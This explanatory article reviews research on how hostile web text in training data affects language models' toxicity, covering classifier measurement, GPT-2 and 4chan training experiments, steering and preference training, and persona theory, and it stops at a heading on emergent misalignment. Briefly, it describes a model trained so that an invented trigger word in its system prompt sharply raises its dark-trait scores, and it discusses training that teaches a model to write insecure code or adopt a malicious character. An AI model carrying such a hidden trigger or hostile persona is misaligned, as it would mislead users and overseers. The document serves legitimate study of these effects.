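# Hostile text in training data: what it does to language models, and how filters and system prompts suppress it

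## How a chat model is trained, and how hostility in its text is measured

A large language model is a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Developers train them on enormous collections of text, much of it from the web. The web contains plenty of insults, threats and contempt, but the finished assistants are mostly polite.

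That politeness has two possible explanations. Hostile text may teach a model only how hostile people write, or it may also incline the model to write that way itself, with later training and filters hiding the inclination. The difference matters to anyone who relies on the filters, because when one fails, a model that only knows how to write hostile text won't do so unless asked, but a model with the inclination will do so even unprompted.

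### From web text to a chat assistant

Training starts with a large collection of text. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, was trained on about 40 gigabytes of English web pages. GPT-3 added books, Wikipedia and Common Crawl, a broad scrape of the web. Hostile text enters at this stage. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) found abusive text both in GPT-2's collection and in an open copy of it. A developer can keep some of it out with a data filter, which is a rule or classifier that removes text before training.

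The training program then gives the model a stretch of text, and the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next (a token is a word or a fragment of one). If the model gave the actual next token probability p, its penalty is −log p, and the program adjusts the model's internal numbers slightly to reduce that penalty. Suppose the next token in an angry thread is an insult. A model that gave the insult a 1% chance gets a penalty of 4.6, and a model that gave it 50% gets 0.7. The formula is the same for insults and cooking instructions, so a model that never expected insults would simply be worse at predicting web text.

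This stage produces a base model, which does little except continue documents. Given the first half of an angry comment, it tends to produce an angry second half, because that is what usually followed in the training text. To generate text, the software draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it, and repeats. The same prompt can therefore lead to different continuations, so measuring a model takes many samples per prompt.

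Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers give it sample conversations to imitate. In preference training, people or another model compare two replies, and the developer adjusts the model towards the preferred one. In refusal training, the examples show the model declining harmful requests. Raters seldom prefer an insulting reply, so post-training usually reduces hostility, though bad examples could increase it. *PolygloToxicityPrompts* (Ai2, 2024) tested models on 425,000 openings from web text in 17 languages and found that post-trained models produced less toxic output than base models. Among base models of one family, toxicity rose with size, up to a point.

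Two further controls work after training, without changing the model's parameters. A system prompt contains instructions that the developer or operator places before the user's first message, such as to be courteous or to play a foul-mouthed character. An output filter checks or alters the model's text before the user sees it. A user who receives a clean reply cannot tell whether the model wrote it that way or the filter changed it.

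Li, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Psychological Safety of Large Language Models*, sort the usual remedies roughly into work on the data, on fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) and on the output. Only work on the data happens before the model has learned what abusive text looks like.

### Being able to write abuse and tending to write it

People who call a model "toxic" may mean that at least one prompt can get it to write abuse. They may mean that it writes abuse by default, in response to a neutral prompt or no prompt at all. Or they may mean that it writes abuse only under certain cues, such as an abusive opening or an instruction to play a bully.

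A disposition is what a model tends to do in a stated range of situations, such as writing abuse by default or in response to a cue. The mere ability to write abuse is not a disposition, and nearly every capable model has it, since a model that could not produce an insult could hardly translate a novel or help moderate a forum. One abusive reply proves the ability, however contrived the prompt. To show a default tendency, a researcher has to sample many replies to ordinary prompts and count the abusive ones. To show that a tendency depends on a cue, the researcher has to compare the counts with and without the cue.

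Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu (2026) ran that comparison on seven open models in *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models*. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, had a toxicity figure of 98.75% with toxic prompts and 20.33% with non-toxic prompts. For the post-trained "Instruct" version, the figures were 62.79% and 2.58%. Post-training nearly removed the model's default tendency to produce toxic text but weakened its response to toxic prompts much less, so the model was clearly still able to produce such text.

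The exact levels are somewhat doubtful. Zhang and colleagues describe the percentage as an average toxicity score, but an average of 0.99 can't be right if the maximum for the same model and prompts is 0.84, as they report. The difference between the two versions is more reliable than any single figure. Next-token prediction trains a base model to continue abusive sentences abusively, so a high rate in a base model is weak evidence of anything like a hostile character.

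### Overt and implicit hostility

Overt hostility, such as "Shut up, you idiot", can be recognised from the words alone. It includes insults, slurs, threats and profanity. Implicit hostility has to be inferred from context. Waseem, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Abuse*, give the example of a comment that called someone's intelligence "breathtaking". Read alone, the comment is a compliment, but the writer was mocking a beauty pageant contestant who had just answered a question poorly.

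Waseem and colleagues liken the distinction between explicit and implicit hostility to the one linguists draw between denotation, a word's literal meaning, and connotation, its associations in a given culture. Implicit hostility can take the form of sarcasm or substitution. Users of some forums, for example, used the names of ordinary technology products as code for ethnic slurs so that a list of forbidden words wouldn't catch them. The annotator instructions for *Latent Hatred* (2021), a collection of implicit hate speech, include stereotyping and misinformation as further forms.

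Overtly offensive language can also be hard to classify. Members of a group may use a slur among themselves without hostility, and friends swear at each other. Researchers' labels are inconsistent too. *Towards a comprehensive taxonomy of online abusive language informed by machine leaning* (Hosseini Moghaddam, Lyons and colleagues, 2025) compares the labelling schemes of 18 datasets. In one scheme, "hate speech" covered only threats and incitement, and insults were labelled "offensive language", while in others "hate speech" covered all three. A reported rate of hate speech is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which scheme was used.

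### How a classifier turns people's ratings into a score

Researchers can't read millions of model outputs, so they use a classifier that gives each text a toxicity score, usually from 0 to 1. For most of the past decade that classifier has been Perspective API, a free service from Jigsaw, a unit of Google. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 241 papers that use or study it. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and likely to drive someone out of a discussion.

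Rieder and Skop (2021) reconstructed how Jigsaw built Perspective in *The fabrics of machine moderation*. Paid online workers read comments from sources such as Wikipedia's discussion pages, without the surrounding conversation, and rated each on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated every comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. A neural network then learned to predict the label from the words. Jigsaw's later documentation, reposted by the software project ModsysML, describes a simpler rule in which three to ten people rate each comment and the label is the fraction who call it toxic. If six of ten do, the label is 0.6.

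So the score estimates how many readers would object to the text, and doesn't directly measure how bad it is. A mild swear word that everybody recognises as rude can score higher than a calmly worded threat that half the readers miss.

Researchers disagree about whether to read the score as a probability. Gehman and colleagues do, because Jigsaw had calibrated the scores, meaning it had adjusted them to match observed frequencies. Hartmann and colleagues object that Jigsaw did so on a collection that was half toxic and half harmless, which no real body of text resembles. On such a collection, a score s corresponds to odds of s/(1 − s) that the text is toxic. If only 5% of the texts in another collection are toxic, and the classifier otherwise behaves the same, those odds are multiplied by 0.05/0.95. A score of 0.9 then means about a 32% chance that the text is toxic, and a score of 0.5 means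 a 5% chance. Hartmann and colleagues therefore have the stronger argument where abuse is rare.

The classifier processes only the first 501 characters of a text and receives no information about the speaker, the target or the preceding conversation, so a sentence gets the same score whether a friend or a stalker wrote it. Terms for groups that attract abuse appear often in abusive comments, so the network learned to associate the terms themselves with toxicity, and early versions scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Hartmann and colleagues also cite a test in which an insult scored 0.97 in English and 0.10 in Hindi. The classifier mostly misses implicit hostility. *A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) reports that a newer version, even after extra training on covertly toxic comments, ranked a covertly toxic comment above a harmless one only about 61% of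 the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

The score is also less reliable on machine-written text. Three of the *RealToxicityPrompts* researchers judged samples of both kinds and agreed with the classifier on 88% of 100 web documents, but on only 80% of 100 passages by GPT-2.

Jigsaw retrained the classifier from time to time without publishing a log of the changes or letting researchers keep using an older version. Hartmann and colleagues report that when other researchers rescored the *RealToxicityPrompts* prompts with a later version, the number labelled toxic fell by 49%. Scores from different years are therefore not comparable unless someone rescores all the texts with the same version. Developers have also used the classifier both to filter training data and to grade the resulting models. Hostility that it misses stays in the training data, and it then misses the same kind of hostility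 in the model's output.

The service will close on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Some researchers already use a language model to rate text instead. In *Jagged Judges* (2026), the model receives a written toxicity policy, with entries for coded language and mockery, and rates a text from 1 to 5. This makes the definition of toxicity explicit, but it now depends on whoever writes the policy.

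### The two standard measures

Most research on toxicity in language models reports two numbers that Gehman and colleagues introduced. They took 100,000 sentences from web pages and used the first half of each as a prompt. A model writes 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt, and the classifier scores every continuation. The score of continuation j of prompt i is s(i, j), and the number of prompts is N.

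- Expected maximum toxicity = (1/N) × Σᵢ maxⱼ s(i, j). For each prompt, take the worst of the 25 scores, then average over prompts.
- Toxicity probability = the share of prompts for which maxⱼ s(i, j) ≥ 0.5, in other words those with at least one toxic continuation.

Gehman and colleagues report both numbers separately for toxic and non-toxic prompts, and for some models also for text written with no prompt at all. This separates a model's default tendency from its response to a toxic prompt. A single figure for the whole set would be hard to interpret, because they drew equal numbers of sentences from each quarter of the toxicity scale, which made abusive sentences far more common in the set than on the web.

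Both measures depend on the worst case, which can mislead. Suppose that for some prompt Model A writes 24 continuations that score 0.1 and one that scores 0.9, while all 25 from Model B score 0.6. A is worse by expected maximum toxicity (0.9 against 0.6), and the two are equal by toxicity probability. But B is worse by the plain average, which Ai2 used (0.6 against 0.13).

A model can have a high toxicity probability even if few of its continuations are toxic. If each continuation independently has a 2% chance of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic continuation in 25 is 1 − 0.98^25, or about 40%. Under the same assumption of independence, a toxicity probability of 50%, roughly what Gehman and colleagues found for base models on non-toxic prompts, requires a toxic rate of only 2.7% per continuation.

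That conversion assumes that every prompt carries the same risk, which isn't true of real prompts. If the same 2% of toxic continuations all came from a few prompts that always produced abuse, the toxicity probability would also be 2%. This model would have the same overall rate of toxic continuations as one that is slightly risky on every prompt, but it would be abusive only in response to those few prompts.

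The number of samples matters just as much. *Aya Model* (2024), a paper on a multilingual model, notes that both measures rise with it. If 2% of a model's continuations are scored as toxic, the toxicity probability is 18% with 10 continuations per prompt and 87% with 100. Classifier errors also accumulate with more samples. If the classifier wrongly scored 1% of harmless continuations at 0.5 or above, a model that never wrote anything abusive would still have a toxicity probability of 22% with 25 continuations. Jigsaw's documentation advised machine learning researchers who filter data to use a cut-off of 0.9 or 0.95, well above the standard measure's 0.5.

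Test settings also vary from paper to paper. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, used continuations of up to 100 tokens, and longer continuations have more room for abusive text. It also gave every empty continuation a toxicity score of 0, because an empty reply could represent a chatbot refusing to respond. Empty continuations can therefore lower a model's overall toxicity score.

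## What adding hostile text to training does to a model

Two models usually differ in size, training text and post-training, and any of these could explain a difference between their toxicity scores. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers train copies of the same model on different text, keep everything else constant and compare the copies. Training a language model from scratch is expensive, so most of these experiments use small models or give a finished model a short period of extra training.

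### Abuse in web text and abuse from harmless prompts

Gehman and colleagues first ran Perspective API over two web collections of about 8 million documents each. In the collection OpenAI had used for GPT-2, 4.3% of documents scored 0.5 or higher for toxicity, compared with 2.1% in the open copy. Earlier research had put abusive content at between 0.1% and 3% of online text, so neither collection was unusually hostile. OpenAI's collection had the higher rate even though the company had blocked links from a list of offensive Reddit forums. It contained at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on r/The_Donald, to which Reddit had restricted access, and 4,000 from r/WhiteRights, which Reddit had banned.

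Models trained on such text wrote abuse even after harmless prompts. In 25 attempts at each non-toxic prompt, GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of prompts, GPT-3 for 50% and GPT-1 for 60%. A few hundred prompts led every model in the study to write something that scored 0.9 or more for toxicity. The harmless prompts in this group tended to contain an opening quotation mark or the start of a stock phrase, such as "full of". An obscenity often completes that phrase on the web, so a model that predicts web text well will sometimes write one.

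Comparisons between the models suggested that the training text caused the abuse. GPT-1, which was trained on books, wrote more abuse than GPT-2, a model of similar size trained on web text, and the books also contained a lot of toxic text. GPT-3 had more than a thousand times as many parameters as the version of GPT-2 tested, but it was trained on similar text and had almost the same toxicity scores. The models also differed in other ways, so these comparisons are only weak evidence.

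### Training GPT-2 further on toxic documents

Gehman and colleagues also varied only the training text. They continued GPT-2's next-token training on about 150,000 documents from the open web collection, using toxic documents for one copy of the model and non-toxic documents for another. The table gives the toxicity probability over 25 attempts.

| Version of GPT-2 | No prompt | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
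|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.33 | 0.48 | 0.88 |
| Further trained on non-toxic documents | 0.09 | 0.23 | 0.59 |
| Further trained on toxic documents | 0.93 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

Without a prompt, every attempt starts from the same point, so the attempts are independent. The probability of at least one abusive passage in 25 attempts therefore converts into a rate per passage. For the original model, that rate is 1 − 0.67^(1/25), or about 1.6%. It falls to 0.4% after training on non-toxic documents and rises to 10% after training on toxic ones. The choice of documents changed the rate by a factor of more than 25.

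Further training on non-toxic documents had much less effect on the response to toxic prompts. The copy trained this way still produced abuse for 59% of them. It had already learned from abusive text in its original training, and Gehman and colleagues suggest that models may memorise such text, or that toxic examples may be harder to unlearn than others.

The experiment used the same classifier to choose the documents and grade the output, which is a weakness. The classifier's bias against mentions of minority groups, for example, could make the copy trained on "toxic" documents look more hostile than it is. This is unlikely to explain a 25-fold difference, but it makes the exact size of the difference uncertain.

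### Adding 4chan posts from the start

Extra training on a finished base model can't show how the model would have turned out if its original training data had contained a different amount of abuse. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this by training Olmo-1B, an open model with about 1 billion parameters, from scratch on several mixtures of clean and hostile text. The clean text came from C4, a collection of web text from which its makers had removed most toxic and low-quality pages. The hostile text came from the "politically incorrect" board of 4chan, an anonymous forum with very little moderation.

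Li and colleagues trained models on a fixed amount of C4 text, adding enough 4chan posts to make up 0%, 5%, 10%, 15%, 20% or 25% of the training data. The total grew from 20.1 billion to 25.7 billion tokens. Because the amount of clean text stayed the same, a worse result could not be due to having less of it to learn from. The researchers trained each version twice with different random seeds to reduce the influence of chance.

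Adding 4chan posts to the training data had little effect on the models' general ability. Li and colleagues compared versions trained on the same number of tokens. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, was 31.2% with no 4chan data, 32.8% with 20% 4chan data and 31.4% with 25%. These are weak models, since guessing gives 25%. They got steadily better at recognising toxic statements as the share of 4chan posts grew, which fits an earlier finding by Longpre and colleagues that filtering out toxic text weakens this ability.

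Li and colleagues measured how much abuse the models wrote using 3,000 prompts from RealToxicityPrompts and 3,000 from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements whose toxic examples target 13 demographic groups. Perspective API scored the continuations, here on a scale from 0 to 100. With 10% 4chan data, the base model's toxicity rose from 41.4 to 49.5 on ToxiGen and from 31.2 to 46.1 on RealToxicityPrompts. So far the result agrees with the GPT-2 experiment.

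### Correcting the models afterwards

Li and colleagues then tried to make each model less toxic, and the order reversed. Their main method was steering, which shifts a model's internal activity while it writes. They fed the model toxic and non-toxic statements and recorded the activity in each attention head, a component that carries information from one token to another. For each head they fitted a probe, a simple classifier that separates the two kinds of statement with a flat boundary. The direction across that boundary is the head's "toxicity direction". During generation, they gave the activity of 30 heads a weak, medium or strong push away from toxicity along these directions.

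They also tried a written instruction to be respectful and avoid toxic content, as well as two common post-training methods: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates sample answers, and direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training. The last two columns of the table give the average prediction penalty per token on ordinary web text, where lower is better.

| Treatment | ToxiGen, clean model | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | *RealToxicityPrompts*, clean model | *RealToxicityPrompts*, 10% 4chan | Penalty, clean model | Penalty, 10% 4chan |
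|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Written instruction | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 39.3 | 37.6 | 28.0 | 25.8 | 2.68 | 2.71 |
| DPO | 38.9 | 27.5 | 29.7 | 13.0 | 2.71 | 2.73 |

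Under every treatment, the model trained with 4chan text was less toxic than the clean model. With weak steering it scored 16.3 on ToxiGen, against 36.3 for the clean model, and the steering barely worsened its text prediction. With DPO the advantage was 11 points on ToxiGen and nearly 17 on RealToxicityPrompts, while with supervised fine-tuning it was only about two points on each. The DPO result is probably the most relevant to commercial assistants, since developers commonly use preference training and seldom steer a model's internal activity in a finished product. The preference data was also general-purpose and not designed to remove toxicity.

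Strong steering produced the lowest scores but damaged the model. The 4chan-trained model's penalty rose from 2.62 to 3.23. Taking the exponential of each penalty shows that this is like going from choosing among about 14 equally likely tokens to choosing among about 25. The model had become much worse at predicting ordinary text, which usually means less fluent writing.

Steering at the same strength damaged the 4chan-trained model more, so comparing the two models at equal strength is slightly unfair to the clean one. It is fairer to compare them at equal damage. The clean model under strong steering and the 4chan-trained model under medium steering had almost the same penalty, 2.88 and 2.85. At those settings, the 4chan-trained model was far less toxic on ToxiGen, at 8.2 against 19.8, but slightly more toxic on RealToxicityPrompts, at 14.3 against 13.3. The 4chan-trained model's advantage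 under steering therefore holds on both tests when the steering is gentle, but only on ToxiGen when it is stronger.

The toxicity of the steered models fell until 4chan posts made up 10% of the training data and then rose again, although it stayed below that of the steered clean model. DPO gave a similar curve, with the lowest toxicity at 10% or 15%. Li and colleagues don't recommend 10% as a general figure and advise developers to find the right share by experiment.

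### Why a more familiar concept might be easier to remove

Li and colleagues explain the result through the geometry of a model's internal activity. At each step, a language model represents the text it has read as a long list of numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in a space with many dimensions. Researchers have found that some concepts, such as toxicity, correspond to directions in that space. The further the point lies along the toxicity direction, the more strongly the model represents the text as toxic.

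A model has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so their directions can't all be at right angles to one another. Li and colleagues define the entanglement of a concept as its overlap with whichever other concept lies closest to it:

Eᵢ = max over j ≠ i of |vᵢ · vⱼ|

Here vᵢ is the direction of concept i, scaled to length 1. The dot product of two directions is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 0 at right angles and 1 if they coincide. The formula ignores the sign because exactly opposite directions are as entangled as identical ones, since moving along one always changes the other.

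Steering a model away from toxicity also steers it away from concepts whose directions overlap with toxicity's. If an engineer pushes the model's activity 10 units away from toxicity, and another concept's direction overlaps with toxicity by 0.8, the activity also moves 8 units away from that concept. If the concept is useful, such as medical vocabulary, the model gets worse at it. With an overlap of 0.1, the activity would move only 1 unit away from it, so the engineer could push much harder.

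A simple example is three concepts in a plane. When their lines are as far apart as possible, they meet at 60 degrees, and each concept has an entanglement of 0.5. If two of the lines are instead 20 degrees apart and the third is as far from both as possible, the third concept's entanglement falls to 0.17, while the other two rise to 0.94. One concept can therefore get a cleaner direction, but the others become more entangled. Under the proposal, training gives the cleaner directions to concepts that appear often. Toxicity is rare in a collection like C4, so it may have to share its direction with unrelated concepts.

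There is a limit to how well any arrangement can do. For N concepts in M dimensions, with N greater than M, the largest entanglement is at least

√((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)).

This is the Welch bound, from signal theory. It holds because the squared overlaps between all ordered pairs of directions, including each direction with itself, add up to at least N²/M. Each direction's overlap with itself is 1, which accounts for N of the total. The rest is spread over the N(N − 1) ordered pairs of different directions, so their average squared overlap is at least (N − M)/((N − 1)M). The largest overlap is at least the square root of that average.

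Li and colleagues tested the proposal on a toy model with 4 dimensions. Its training data came from three random processes that each produced 4 distinct sequences, so the model had 12 concepts to represent. The researchers made one process rarer than the other two, by varying amounts, and trained the model ten times on each mixture. Concepts from the common processes had an entanglement of about 0.8, well above the theoretical minimum of √(8/44), or about 0.43. Concepts from the rare process were more entangled when it made up little of the data, and approached the same level as its share grew.

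Evidence from the language models themselves is less direct. Li and colleagues compared probes on the attention heads of the clean model with probes on those of the model trained with 25% 4chan data. The second model's probes were about one percentage point more accurate on average at separating toxic statements from harmless ones, and more of them were very accurate. Of the 50 vocabulary items closest to each model's toxicity direction, about 6 were toxic words in the clean model and 11 in the 4chan model.

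*On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025), by Jack Merullo and colleagues, independently supports the idea that frequency matters. They found that a model is more likely to represent a factual relation, such as that between a country and its capital, as a simple direction if the training text often mentions the two things together. They studied facts, so it is uncertain whether the finding extends to a tone of voice like contempt.

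The explanation has gaps. A probe can become more accurate without its direction becoming less entangled, and Li and colleagues measured entanglement only in the toy model. The Welch bound doesn't help much, because nobody knows how many concepts a language model represents. Even with an unlimited number, the bound never exceeds 1/√M, or about 0.03 for the 1,024 dimensions that Li and colleagues give for Olmo-1B. If toxicity is badly entangled in such a model, this bound isn't the reason. The theory also doesn't predict that steering would work less well beyond 10%, since more data should make the direction even cleaner.

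A different explanation is that 4chan posts are easy to tell apart from C4 pages. They are short, informal and full of the forum's own slang, so a model could learn a single "4chan" direction and lose most of its toxicity when steering or DPO suppresses that direction. Hostility on the ordinary web is scattered through news comments, fiction and reviews, and might be harder to separate from other text. Ruling this explanation out would require another model trained on the same amount of polite forum text, which Li and colleagues didn't train.

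*Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) reports an experiment with a control of this general kind, though it removed text instead of adding it. The researchers trained very small models on text in which 3.39% of sentences were toxic or hateful. Removing those sentences reduced the models' measured social bias and slightly harmed their performance. Removing an equal number of non-toxic sentences harmed performance just as much but didn't reduce bias to the same degree. The toxic sentences themselves therefore had an effect, at least on bias, which is different from abusive language.

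### How far the 4chan result extends

Li and colleagues' models had 1 billion parameters and were trained on 20 to 26 billion tokens, whereas developers now train large models on trillions. The toxicity scores also came from a single classifier, Perspective API, which mostly misses implicit hostility. This is a particular problem with ToxiGen, which was designed to contain hate speech without obvious slurs. A steered model that scores 2.6 on it may have stopped being hostile, or it may have switched to insinuations that the classifier misses. The probes were also trained on ToxiGen statements, and half of the test prompts came from ToxiGen, which may partly explain why steering worked so much better on those prompts.

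Experiments from 2026 have studied related questions but have not repeated the 4chan test on a larger model. The closest is *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026). The researchers made six copies of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model, which had processed about 49 billion tokens. They then trained each copy on 500 million tokens of a different kind of text and put all six through identical post-training. One copy was trained on ordinary web text and another on "safety text", which combined harmful requests and unsafe draft replies with critiques of those drafts. Some of the safety text came from *RealToxicityPrompts*.

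After supervised fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. DPO then reduced refusals by 32.2 percentage points in the web-text copy but only 24.0 in the safety-text copy. Training a copy on discussions of how AI models should behave, without the unsafe drafts, gave it little or no such protection. This result agrees with one of Li and colleagues' points, that earlier exposure to bad material can change how a model responds to later training even when its behaviour looks the same beforehand. But the safety text contained critiques as well as bad examples, so the experiment doesn't show which mattered.

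Lu and colleagues also found that the safety text had to come last, immediately before post-training, and that its effect almost disappeared when the 500 million tokens made up only a few ten-thousandths of the text the model had already been trained on. If the same is true of the 4chan result, a fixed amount of hostile text would have little effect on a model trained on trillions of tokens, and a developer would have to keep the proportion high.

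Fine-tuning on forum text can make a model's replies more toxic. In *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026), researchers had a model write replies to 128 toxic messages. Without fine-tuning on forum text, none of the model's replies scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Fine-tuning on Reddit conversations multiplied the odds of a toxic reply by 4.7, and up to 9.9% of replies crossed that threshold. The researchers had suspected that the model was copying the abusive user it was answering, but toxicity was slightly lower, at 7.6%, when the model also received that user's earlier comments, so they attributed the increase to the Reddit training.

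The order of training may explain why this result differs from Li and colleagues'. In their experiment, the correction came after the hostile text, whereas here the forum text came last.

Scott and Roberts (2026), in *KARMA*, trained a classifier to predict which comments Reddit users would vote up, then rewarded language models for replies that the classifier rated highly. They found no consistent effect on toxicity. When this training used Reddit conversations, toxicity rose from 0.069 to 0.093 in an 8-billion-parameter Llama model but fell from 0.071 to 0.037 in a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. When it used ordinary chat data with the same reward, toxicity fell overall. This method is a weaker form of exposure than the others because it trains models to write replies that Reddit users would like, not to predict Reddit comments.

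### Popular posts and "dark" personality scores

*LLMs Can Get "Brain Rot"* (Xing, Hong and colleagues, 2025) tested whether trivial but engaging social media posts harm language models, as they are said to harm people. The widely discussed experiment found that training on such posts gave a model a nastier personality. This appears to contradict the 4chan result, but the posts were not chosen for being abusive.

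The researchers built two collections of "junk" from a public set of about a million posts on Twitter, now X. The first contained posts of fewer than 30 tokens with more than 500 likes, reposts, replies and quotes in total. Its controls were posts of more than 100 tokens with no engagement. For the second, a language model sorted posts by quality, and those with clickbait, conspiracy theories or superficial lifestyle content counted as junk. The junk was a little more hostile than the controls. A different classifier, which scored toxicity from 0 to 1, gave the popular posts an average of 0.052 and their controls 0.031.

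Xing and colleagues continued training four small chat models on next-token prediction, using about 1.2 million tokens of junk or control posts, then briefly fine-tuned each model on instruction examples. They measured personality with TRAIT, a multiple-choice test in which the model chooses what to do in everyday situations. The score for a trait is the percentage of answers that fit it. Three of the traits are the "dark triad" of psychology: psychopathy (callousness), narcissism (self-importance) and Machiavellianism (manipulativeness). The scores for Llama 3 8B, the most strongly affected model, were as follows.

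| Trait | Before | After control posts | After popular junk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | 2.2 | 39.7 | 75.7 |
| Narcissism | 33.5 | 21.9 | 47.0 |
| Machiavellianism | 17.8 | 23.7 | 33.0 |
| Agreeableness | 75.6 | 75.3 | 64.3 |

About half of the rise in psychopathy also occurred with the control posts, which were long, unpopular and hardly ever toxic. The instruction examples don't explain this, because the original model had received the same ones. More likely, any further next-token training wears away some of the post-training that had made the model agreeable. Another test by Xing and colleagues supports this. After further training on clean C4 text, the model's risk score on a set of harmful requests rose from 61.4 to 75.2, compared with 68.0 after the control posts and 88.8 after the junk.

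The other models did not react the same way. In Qwen2.5 7B, psychopathy was 0.3 after control posts and 1.1 after popular junk. In Qwen3 4B it was 0.8 and 2.1, both far below that model's original 21.5. In Llama 3 8B, the low-quality posts had weaker effects than the popular posts, although they exceeded their controls in toxicity by a wider margin. They raised psychopathy from 25.8 to 46.1 but slightly lowered narcissism and Machiavellianism. If hostility in the posts were the main cause, one would expect the low-quality posts to have the stronger effects. Xing and colleagues treat the toxicity and anger in the junk only as possible contributors.

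They also tried to repair the damage in Llama 3 8B. Training on up to 50,000 instruction examples helped more than further training on clean web text, but neither returned the model to its original performance. After the best repair, accuracy on science questions that call for written-out reasoning was still 17.3 percentage points lower than the original model's, and risk on harmful requests was 17.4 points higher. The repair tests measured reasoning, reading of long texts and safety, but not personality, so it is unknown whether the same training would lower the psychopathy score. A further test on a 70-billion-parameter model found a drop in reasoning but didn't measure personality either.

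### Default tendencies and responses to cues

Of these experiments, the one on GPT-2 gives the clearest evidence that hostile text changes a model's disposition rather than giving it a new ability. The original model already wrote abuse in 1.6% of unprompted passages, and training on toxic documents raised this to 10%. Li and colleagues' base models moved in the same direction.

This tendency still depends heavily on context. The GPT-2 copy trained on toxic documents had a toxicity probability of 0.77 when given a non-toxic prompt, compared with 0.93 when given no prompt. Some of that gap may come from differences between prompts, but a harmless opening probably also made a harmless continuation more likely. Li and colleagues' written instruction, only a few sentences long, had a larger effect. It cut the 4chan-trained model's score on *RealToxicityPrompts* from 46.1 to 24.8 and barely changed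 the clean model's. This result is easier to explain if the model had learned which kinds of text contain abuse, and could use the instruction to tell them apart, than if it had acquired a general inclination towards abuse.

A base model's default behavior also poorly predicts the finished assistant's. After DPO, the model with the more toxic base version was the less toxic of the two. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) varied the text about AI in the training data and likewise reports that post-training removed most of the data's effect on dark-triad scores, although the results for psychopathy were inconclusive.

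Low scores after post-training don't rule out a hostile response to a particular cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) gives an extreme example, a model trained to associate an invented word with unsafe behaviour. The model normally scored low on all three dark traits in TRAIT, but when its system prompt contained the word, all three scores rose almost to the top of the scale and agreeableness fell.

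Li and colleagues report a single score for each test set, combining toxic and harmless prompts, so the same possibility remains open for their results. The lower scores after steering or DPO could mean that the model wrote less abuse by default, that it was less influenced by toxic prompts, or both.

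## How hostile characters in the text become a character the assistant can take on

The GPT-2 and 4chan experiments counted abusive passages. They didn't show whether a model that writes insults has only learned the wording or is imitating the kind of person who insults people. People who insult strangers often do other unpleasant things, so if a model imitates a type of person, training it on one kind of bad behaviour could lead to other kinds.

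### Many speakers in one model

Web text has millions of authors, and a model predicts the next word better if it can infer what sort of person is writing. A forum user who has sneered in three posts will probably sneer in the fourth. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) uses "persona" for the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Predicting behaviour takes both the persona and the situation, because the same person can write formally at work and casually with friends.

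In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) apply this idea to AI assistants. They propose that a base model learns to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional characters and the AI systems of science fiction. Post-training then selects and refines one character, which they call the Assistant. The software presents a user's question to the model as part of a dialogue, and the model writes the Assistant's lines much as it would write those of a character in a story. A system prompt can also change the character. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, credit the idea to several earlier writers and are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour it explains.

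On this account, every training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. The reasoning resembles Bayes' rule:

odds that the Assistant is malicious, after the example = odds before × (chance that a malicious character gives this reply ÷ chance that a helpful character gives it)

Suppose the odds of malice start at 1 to 99, and the example is code with a hidden security hole. If a malicious programmer would write it half the time and a competent, honest one 1% of the time, the example multiplies the odds by 50. The probability of malice rises from 1% to about 34%, and a second such example raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for insecure code, say for a security class, both characters would write it, and the odds would hardly change. These numbers are invented, and training changes a model in small steps without applying the rule directly. But the account can be tested, because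 it implies that training on one narrow kind of bad behaviour should spread to other behaviour of the same character, unless the context makes the behaviour innocent.

*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* gives a slightly different account, in which post-training assembles the Assistant from fragments of many speakers. The Assistant would then inherit its values from those fragments, and could pick up contempt from some of them without being a hostile character overall.

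### Emergent misalignment

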